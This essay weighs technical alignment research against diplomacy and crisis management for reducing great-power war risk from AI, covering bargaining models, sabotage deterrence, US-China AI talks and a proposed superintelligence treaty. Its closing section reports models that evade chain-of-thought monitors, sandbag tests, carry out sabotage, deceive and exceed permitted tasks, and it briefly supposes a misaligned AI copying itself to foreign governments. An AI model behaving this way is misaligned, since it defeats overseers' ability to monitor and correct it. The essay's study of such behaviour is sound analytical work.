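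The bargaining example shows how a monopoly could create that motive. Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning now, but expects B's own AI to make the odds even again in a year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to A, while waiting is worth at most 70. This is a serious problem for the view that alignment will bring peace, because a monopoly is worth fighting for only if its owner trusts the system. But Burdette and Demelash reached their conclusion by judging scenarios, since no state has ever had such a monopoly.

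Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why states might not attack to stop a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either one bombing the other over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was already in an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

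Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more to stability than how close anyone actually is to building it. China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to use them better. In that case, a Chinese attack would be self-defeating. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats China as probably able to follow what happens inside American projects. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism lowers the risk of an early attack, though leaders who changed their minds late might have little time to negotiate.

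Briefing government leaders on how powerful AI could become may make them more likely to consider an attack, as Clark (2025) points out in *Import AI 430*. But leaders who do not know about the danger have no reason to negotiate about it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the same logic against those who want the United States to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If both assumptions are true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to fight, and the race also raises the risks of losing control of AI and undermining liberal democracy. This is a good reply to people who accept both assumptions, but it has no force against someone who doubts that AI would give any state such an advantage. That person also has less reason to fear a preventive war.

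### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of attack to prevent an AI race. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its projects, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. To keep the system stable, governments would tell each other in advance how they would escalate and place data centres far from cities.

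Sabotage is more tempting than war because the side that tries it loses less. In the bargaining example, B gets 20 if it waits and A takes everything later. If B could stop A's project, the odds would stay even and B would get 50. If attempting sabotage reduced B's payoff by 5 and worked a quarter of the time, it would be worth 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 − 5 = 22.5, slightly more than waiting. If there were also a 10% chance that A would retaliate and reduce B's payoff by a further 50, the value would fall to 17.5, and B would do better to wait.

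Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in RAND's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and one of them returned to it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. That essay argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. It also argues that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

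Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, but they think sabotage could only slow AI down. Better algorithms would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. As companies improved their defences, covert methods might also stop working, leaving only missiles. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system there. A state will also not be deterred if it does not expect its rivals to attack.

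The proposal would also affect alignment. A slower pace would give safety researchers more time, but states that used AI to watch and obstruct each other would have a reason to build systems that sought power over other people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the net effect would be good.

Another approach is to make falling behind less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it. In the bargaining example, if B's countermeasures kept A's future chance of winning to 60% instead of 90%, B would no longer have a reason to attack. The example also suggests that this approach is more promising than threatening to bomb data centres, because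 neither side would have to detect a secret project in time.

### Fearon's doubt about AI and nuclear weapons

In his chapter of the RAND volume, Fearon rejects the idea that AGI would shift military power enough to justify panic. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the US population, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and an economy transformed by AGI would not change that.

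To escape this situation, a state would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them. For a strike to succeed, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles and destroy them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic way to test them together. The defender could respond cheaply by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks or moving missile submarines into large lakes. If the attacker's missile defences became perfect, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

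In terms of the bargaining example, Fearon argues that AI would not raise A's chance of winning to 90% against a nuclear power, and that the losses from war would far exceed 10. Either change can be enough to make B wait.

His argument is convincing about the conquest of a nuclear power, but weaker about smaller gains. He accepts that better targeting could help China seize Taiwan, and that AI might make a first strike look more promising for a while, which could be dangerous in a crisis. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI might make it much easier to locate warheads and submarines, and that even the belief that a rival could do this might make nuclear powers quicker to launch. Rendall and colleagues add that people may be no better at judging what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal than gorillas are at predicting how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a good reason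 to be uncertain, but not to expect the worst.

Fearon's objection is a reason to think a preventive war over AI is less likely, but it does not show that alignment would prevent war. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation, and the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. Berlin and Cuba were such crises, and Taiwan could be the next. AI that did exactly what the American and Chinese governments wanted would not make either of them care less about Taiwan.

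### What obedient AI could do for peace

Aligned systems might still help governments avoid war. Rendall and colleagues say AI could give leaders advice less distorted by emotion and faulty reasoning, help monitor arms-control agreements, and let states make promises they could not break. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, hopes that AGI would improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. She also suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer than a long period in which neither side knew how far the other had got.

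Better advice would help most with wars that start by mistake. If both sides think they will probably win, at least one is wrong, and an honest adviser might tell it so. But Fearon doubts that AI could predict whether a particular crisis would lead to war, because the outcome depends on too much unavailable information and there are no real tests to learn from. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an experiment in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation. An AI adviser that assumed everyone was rational might also have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

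Good advice would not help with the commitment problem, though. B already understands its position perfectly. An honest adviser would tell B to attack.

Monitoring could help more. If A agreed to limit its AI, B could check that it had done so instead of relying on A's promise. Aligned AI could speed up the checking, but B could not trust a system that obeyed A, so the two states would need tools that both could inspect.

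The same difficulty affects promises. In the bargaining example, peace is possible if A can bind itself to give B 30 of the later 80. A might put an AI system in charge of carrying out the agreement, but if the system obeys its owner, A can order it to stop. To make the promise credible, A would have to build a system that refused such an order and prove to B that it would refuse. Ordinary alignment research could help with both, since it aims to control what a system does and to provide evidence of how it will behave. But A would have to accept a system that followed the agreement instead of A's orders, and someone would still have to negotiate the agreement.

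The strongest reply from advocates of technical safety work is that no peace would last if AI systems were out of control. A misaligned system could send copies of itself to a foreign government, with instructions for use and a promise of world domination. It could also steal secrets to gain bargaining power, and a treaty between the United States and China would not bind it. Alignment is therefore necessary for lasting peace in a world with very powerful AI, though alignment alone cannot produce that peace.

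### Whether confidence could speed up a race

In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, a small gain in safety could lead states to stop waiting and deploy a dangerous system. Confidence in alignment could have a similar effect. In a RAND model of the AGI race, the decision to speed up depends on the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks, and confidence in alignment lowers only the perceived risks.

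Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use rough payoffs to show how much this could matter. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning better whatever the other state does. But with these numbers, racing is never worse either. A state gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

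They stress that only the order of the values matters, and note that extinction might be worse than a rival's victory. Suppose mutual racing is worth −1 because it could end in a loss of control. Holding back is then never worse than racing, and it is better if the other state races. If confidence in alignment, justified or not, raises the value of mutual racing back to 1, racing regains its advantage.

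Some supporters of a race make a similar case. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a large lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on alignment when the most dangerous systems arrived. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would wait while the United States pulled ahead. They also warn that apparent success with early systems could make governments and companies complacent about later ones, just as decades without a nuclear war have led states to act as if deterrence could never fail.

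Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share alignment methods with their rivals, as the United States did during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Sharing the methods would also show that a state wanted to avoid a race, and would prevent safety from becoming another advantage that only the leader had. It would not, however, remove the motive for preventive war if one state's systems were still much more powerful.

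There is little direct evidence that progress in alignment has made any government race faster. But it could, which is a reason to be careful about announcing that alignment has been solved, especially when the evidence for a solution comes from systems weaker than those a state plans to build.

### From "not enough" to the next unit of effort

Technical work alone cannot remove the danger of war. An agreement that gave the loser of an AI race no reason to attack would have to come from politics, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that politics is slow and does not speed up just because AI does. They also argue that some safety research depends on politics. A test showing that a system is dangerous does little good if competition prevents its developer from stopping.

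How much of the total danger alignment could remove depends on how likely each danger is. Suppose that each of the five dangers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that they are independent. The total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and solving alignment lowers it to 7.8%. If the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI is instead 8% and each of the others is 0.5%, the total is 9.8%, and solving alignment lowers it to 2.0%. Alignment is insufficient in both cases, but in the second it removes about four-fifths of the risk.

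Diplomacy is insufficient too, so the choice between it and safety research depends on how much each would reduce the risk. In the second case, research that reduced the risk of a takeover by 1% would remove 0.08 percentage points of risk. Diplomats with the same money would have to reduce the 0.5% risk of preventive war by 16% to match that, or by less if their work also reduced the other dangers.

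## What added diplomacy and crisis management can change

Added diplomacy can affect only some of the causes of war. 80,000 Hours draws on the economist Chris Blattman, who gives five reasons leaders fight even though war is so destructive. A leader may gain personally while others suffer the harm, or may want something intangible such as revenge or status. Each side may be uncertain about the other's strength, or misjudge it badly. The two sides may also face a commitment problem, where one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Crisis channels help mainly with uncertainty and misjudgement, and a verified agreement can ease a commitment problem, but neither does much about a leader who expects to gain personally from a war.

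80,000 Hours points out that most wars have not started by accident, and thinks the next great-power war is more likely to be a deliberate choice. This limits what crisis management can do. Suppose a fifth of the risk comes from accidents and misunderstandings, the other side answers half of all urgent messages sent over a crisis hotline, and an answer prevents a quarter of the wars that would otherwise follow. The hotline then removes 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 2.5%, of the total risk. If the other side answered 80% of the time, it would remove 4%. Given Clare's estimate of about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050, the higher answer rate would lower that chance by about 0.5 percentage points. All the inputs except Clare's are invented, but they show why getting the other side to answer can matter as much as setting up the hotline.

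### Hotlines and naval rules in the Cold War

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a letter between Khrushchev and Kennedy could take about half a day to send, decode and translate. Khrushchev announced his final concession over Moscow radio partly to save time. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teleprinter rather than a telephone so that each side would have a written text to translate carefully.

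The link proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes had been sent. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. Nobody can show that the message prevented a wider war, but the link cost very little.

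Before 1972, American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and some had collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement, signed that year, prohibited simulated attacks on the other side's ships, set rules for signalling and manoeuvring, and required the two navies to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

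Relations were already improving in 1972, so some of the decline might have happened without the agreement. But the navies kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again, which is some evidence that the agreement had its own effect. It probably helped that the participants were naval officers discussing seamanship.

### Why calls to Beijing go unanswered

The United States and China have had a direct phone line between their leaders since the late 1990s and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but American officials have often been unable to get through during crises. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February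 2023.

Specialists usually give three explanations for why China leaves crisis calls unanswered. Chinese officers may have no authority to speak until the top leaders have settled on a position, so there is little point in answering. Some Chinese strategists also think a reliable crisis channel would make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage more of them. This is risk compensation, which can also occur when a dangerous AI system becomes slightly safer. Finally, Beijing uses silence to show displeasure.

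There is good evidence that channels between the United States and China close when tension rises, which is when they would do the most good. The two militaries have held talks on safety at sea and in the air under an agreement signed in 1998. According to UA.News' *США и Китай согласовали повестку морских групп на 2027 год*, which summarises a report in the South China Morning Post, the meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. China also withdrew from climate talks with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan.

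If these explanations are right, better equipment would achieve little. A negotiator would do more good by getting Beijing to let a duty officer answer simple questions about an accident, or to keep one channel open when it suspends others in protest. Either concession would be hard to get, and American officials cannot get them by adding staff in Washington.

The channels are open at the moment. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists a two-day meeting on crisis communication in Washington at the beginning of November 2026 and talks on unsafe encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai, the two sides also reviewed how well they had followed a code for unplanned encounters at sea and agreed on an agenda for 2027. They are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but disagreement within the US administration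 has slowed progress. American analysts and advocates have a better chance of influencing officials in Washington than in Beijing.

### Unofficial dialogue and mediation

From 1957, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. American participants spent years arguing that missile defences would push each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Kosygin rejected this argument when Johnson's government put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that limited such defences. The scientists may have helped change minds in Moscow, but the defences were also expensive and did not work very well, which gave both governments a reason to sign apart from Pugwash.

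The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, had a more visible effect in 1986, when it reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Many American officials had assumed that Moscow would never allow such monitoring, and the project showed that it would. However, the treaty banning all nuclear tests came ten years later and has still not entered into force.

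These cases are famous because something came of them. If 100 dialogues took place and ten preceded a treaty, a history of arms control would mostly describe those ten. Governments are also more likely to let their scientists attend when they already want a deal, in which case the dialogue is partly a result of better relations.

Selection can make diplomacy look worse than it is, too. Mediators often step into the most dangerous crises. Suppose there are 50 hard crises, of which 60% would become wars without help, and 50 easy ones, of which 20% would. Mediators take on 40 of the hard crises and ten of the easy ones, and reduce the chance of war by a quarter in each:

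| | Hard crises | Easy crises | Expected wars | Share that become wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a mediator | 40, at 45% each | 10, at 15% each | 19.5 | 39% |
| Without a mediator | 10, at 60% each | 40, at 20% each | 14 | 28% |

Mediators tend to get involved in more dangerous crises, so comparing outcomes alone would make mediation appear to cause wars. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing crises that were similar at the start, but they cannot observe everything that made a crisis dangerous. The political scientist Kyle Beardsley found in *The Mediation Dilemma* (2011) that mediation tends to reduce fighting in the short term but can leave a more fragile peace, because outside pressure gets the parties to accept terms they later regret. Most of the evidence comes from smaller states and civil wars, so it applies only loosely to the United States and China, which would be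 unlikely to let anyone mediate between them over Taiwan.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was the first notable agreement on AI between the American and Chinese leaders. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give up that control, and it included no way to verify compliance. But it gave officials on both sides agreed wording to build on.

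Unofficial talks on AI had begun by 2019, when the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. The timing alone does not show that these meetings led to the 2024 statement, just as it did not show that Pugwash led to the agreements that followed it.

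Official contact became more regular in 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of a new AI dialogue in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The session took place alongside trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

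The two governments described the dialogue slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and scheduled the exchange for November. The difference in names could matter if Washington later wanted to discuss only the most powerful systems, but so far the two sides appear to mean the same thing.

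Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said one purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

A channel like this would let a government report an AI agent's unauthorised intrusion before the other side had to guess who was behind it. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its embarrassing incidents are too minor to report. It might also fear that a warning would reveal a weakness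 in its systems or look like an admission of guilt.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His sentence, quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, refers to "any military decisions" in one half and only "major military actions" in the other. A commitment covering any military decision would affect much of what armies already do with AI, while one limited to major actions might affect very little. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military decisions.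 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The next session of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, a date that UDN says both sides had confirmed. Three days before, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described the session as due that month and argued that it should cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed.

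Officials were preparing the dialogue within the framework of the trade talks. This gives it senior sponsors but could also expose it to any breakdown in trade relations. In November, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China objected and the dialogue survived, but it would have much more trouble surviving a crisis over Taiwan.

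The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but have not publicly agreed to limit anything. Trump does not seem inclined to go much further. According to VOA, he told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to align it. They think the halt could last decades.

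The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models.

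So that inspectors know where the chips are, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

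That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP could match one of 10²⁴ FLOP today after a little over four years, because 3⁴·² is about 100. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview many of them. A few researchers with a new idea would still be much harder to detect than a data centre.

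A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Other countries would join in return for security and access to AI, or under pressure from sanctions. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps two years.

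They acknowledge that the treaty would end the American lead in AI, put sensitive information at risk during inspections, and create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They also accept that the political will does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding restrictions later. The November talks resemble that first stage, though neither government has said it wants the later restrictions.

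### Whether enforcement would bring war closer

Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, export controls and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a forbidden project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions, some involving force, against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

The treaty would lower the risk of preventive war if inspectors could assure state B in the bargaining example that A was not building the AI that B feared. Inspections would also make B less likely to attack because of a false rumour about a secret project.

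But a treaty gives its members a new reason to use force. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a great-power war over AI is 5% without an agreement and 1% while everyone complies. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a serious violation, and call the chance that enforcement then leads to a great-power war *q*. The total risk with a treaty is roughly 1% + 20% × *q*, so the treaty makes war less likely only if *q* is below 20%. If the violator were a small state without a powerful protector, *q* might be 2% and the total 1.4%. If the violator were the United States or China, *q* might be 30% and the total 7%. Enforcement is more likely to lead to a great-power war when the violator is one of these two powers, which is the reason to have both in the agreement from the start.

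Neither power could easily enforce the treaty against the other. If threats to bomb each other's data centres are not credible now, a treaty would not make them much more credible. Compliance would depend on each power continuing to think a race was worse. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

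The time a violator would need to resume training also matters. The proposal leaves most existing chips in use, so a state that walked out could start training very quickly, and the others might have only weeks to choose between force and acceptance. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem and say that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they chose the milder version because it would be easier to negotiate. For preventing war, the stricter version has a strong advantage because it leaves time for diplomacy.

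### Objections to adding more effort

Another person may be able to help prevent a great-power war even though thousands of officials already want to avoid one. Those officials also want to win their disputes, so a diplomat who warns that a patrol is too risky may lose the argument to an admiral who thinks cancelling it would look weak. Officials also have little time for dangers that are not yet urgent, and few are experts in AI. These limits don't show that a newcomer would do better on central questions such as Taiwan, where governments already employ their best people.

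A harder problem is that experts disagree about what works. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl, 2023), a Founders Pledge guide for donors, finds that scholars cannot agree even on a question as basic as whether a country should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Most theories of nuclear risk are untested because nuclear war has been so rare. Historians cannot know what would have happened under another policy. Forecasters cannot build a track record on such rare events, and war games may not reflect how leaders would behave in a real crisis.

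Some policies could therefore do harm. A US promise not to strike first might calm a crisis, because a rival that did not fear a surprise attack would have less reason to launch early. But it might also lead American allies to doubt their protection and build weapons of their own. The size of the US arsenal is also disputed. James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist who reviewed Ruhl's guide, notes that forces large enough to deter Russia or China alone would be inadequate against both together. But building more weapons could start an arms race. An analyst who persuaded the US government on either question could not be sure of having made war less likely.

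Doubt about whether an intervention helps or harms greatly reduces its expected value. If a policy has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of war by 1% and a 40% chance of raising it by 1%, the expected reduction is 0.6% − 0.4%, or 0.2%. Ignoring the possible harm would give an estimate of 0.6%, three times too high, and assuming the policy was certain to help would give 1%, five times too high.

The doubt is much smaller for some activities than for others. For this reason, Founders Pledge advises donors to look for work with little downside. A clear procedure for reporting an accident seems very unlikely to cause a war, even if Chinese strategists are right that it would encourage some American patrols. Unofficial talks are also fairly safe, though participants can give a false impression of what their government would accept. Changes to nuclear doctrine or a defence commitment are far riskier.

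Outsiders also have little access. A foundation cannot make a Chinese officer answer the telephone, and its grantees may never learn what a government has already decided. This seriously limits crisis diplomacy itself, but preparation often needs no access. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. A small team could write such scenarios from public information. It could also draft what the new incident channel seems to lack, such as a list of events that each side must report and a form for reporting them.

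### What a small grant can buy

Philanthropy's best-known success in this field began the same way. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded Harvard researchers studying what might happen to its nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president brought them together with the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Congress soon authorised $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons, and the resulting Cooperative Threat Reduction programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads.

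Ruhl uses the programme as a case study of how donors can draw on government budgets. If only one in 100 grants of $1 million led to a $400 million government programme, each grant would produce an average of $4 million in public spending. But Nunn was already looking for a way to help secure the Soviet arsenal, so Congress might have acted without the Harvard study. If there was a 50% chance of that, the average would fall to $2 million. The example also comes from an unusual moment, when Moscow wanted American help, and a similar opening with Beijing may not come.

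Ruhl also recommends work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, which specialists call "right of boom". This includes ways to stop a small nuclear war from becoming a large one, such as a hotline between leaders that would still work after an attack. Scouras agrees that governments have relied too heavily on deterrence never failing. Some funders may avoid the subject because they think preparing for a nuclear war makes one more likely.

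The cost-effectiveness of added diplomacy and crisis management is difficult to estimate. In its work on great-power conflict, Founders Pledge does so by listing the possible results of a grant, including harmful ones, and weighting each by its probability, but the summary doesn't give the resulting estimate. Ruhl's guide includes a break-even analysis of how much a grant would have to lower the risk to justify its cost.

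One of the estimates he cites, a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, illustrates the method. If such a war killed 500 million people, the expected toll would be 1.9 million deaths a year. If a donor could instead save a life for $5,000, roughly what the best global health charities need, a $10 million grant would have to save 2,000 lives in expectation to do as well. That would require a relative reduction of about 0.1% in one year's risk. If the grant had a 40% chance of raising the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the reduction when it worked would have to be about 0.5%.

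The break-even reduction depends heavily on the probability of war. Ruhl also cites a range of 0.1% to 10% a year for nuclear war in general. With the same death toll, the break-even reduction is 0.4% at the bottom of that range and 0.004% at the top. No one could detect a change of either size, even after decades. A donor would have to judge the grant by more modest signs, such as whether the two governments adopted the reporting form and whether anyone in Beijing answered the next call.

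## What added technical safety research can change

A donor who funds alignment research can often measure whether a model behaves better afterwards, but will find it much harder to tell whether better behaviour in today's models makes people less likely to lose control of later ones.

### What effort has bought

The clearest recent evidence of progress comes from an Anthropic project that used AI agents as alignment researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and complying with "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them and shared the results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes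 of training on one chip, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours.

For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers measured what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 53% but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by fixing only one version of a fault. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

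For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Together they covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the people.

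The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score. If random variation had a standard deviation of three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high by chance. Luck of that size is far too small to explain the difference on deception, but nobody knows how much the people would have improved with repeated attempts.

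The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips that trained the models. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to bring out the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is early evidence that a weaker AI system can help align a stronger one, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

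Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their method also works only on faults that someone has already described and can measure, so it would not work on a model that hid its goals from everyone who tested it.

### Better behaviour that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports both progress and a setback. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also harder to jailbreak.

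The setback concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers read this text, usually with the help of other AI systems, to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by giving the model such instructions, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

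If monitoring gets worse, a fall in the number of flags becomes weaker evidence of better behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of its tasks and the monitor catches 80. If its successor misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40, the number of flags halves. There is no sign that this explains Astra's result, but ruling it out requires tests that do not depend on the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts also worried that other companies would copy the design of Astra's neural network and take it further, until people could no longer read how a model reasoned.

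In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was also less likely to give up before finishing a job. OpenAI found it difficult to train a model to push through obstacles and still stop at the limits a user had set.

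The cancelled release shows that safety tests can change a company's decision, and that alignment can get worse from one model to the next even at a company that spends heavily on it. But Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had missed the severe misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents in 2026, and has since added tests for that behaviour. It also found that biased reasoning had become less common in its successive models, which it tentatively attributes to changes in training.

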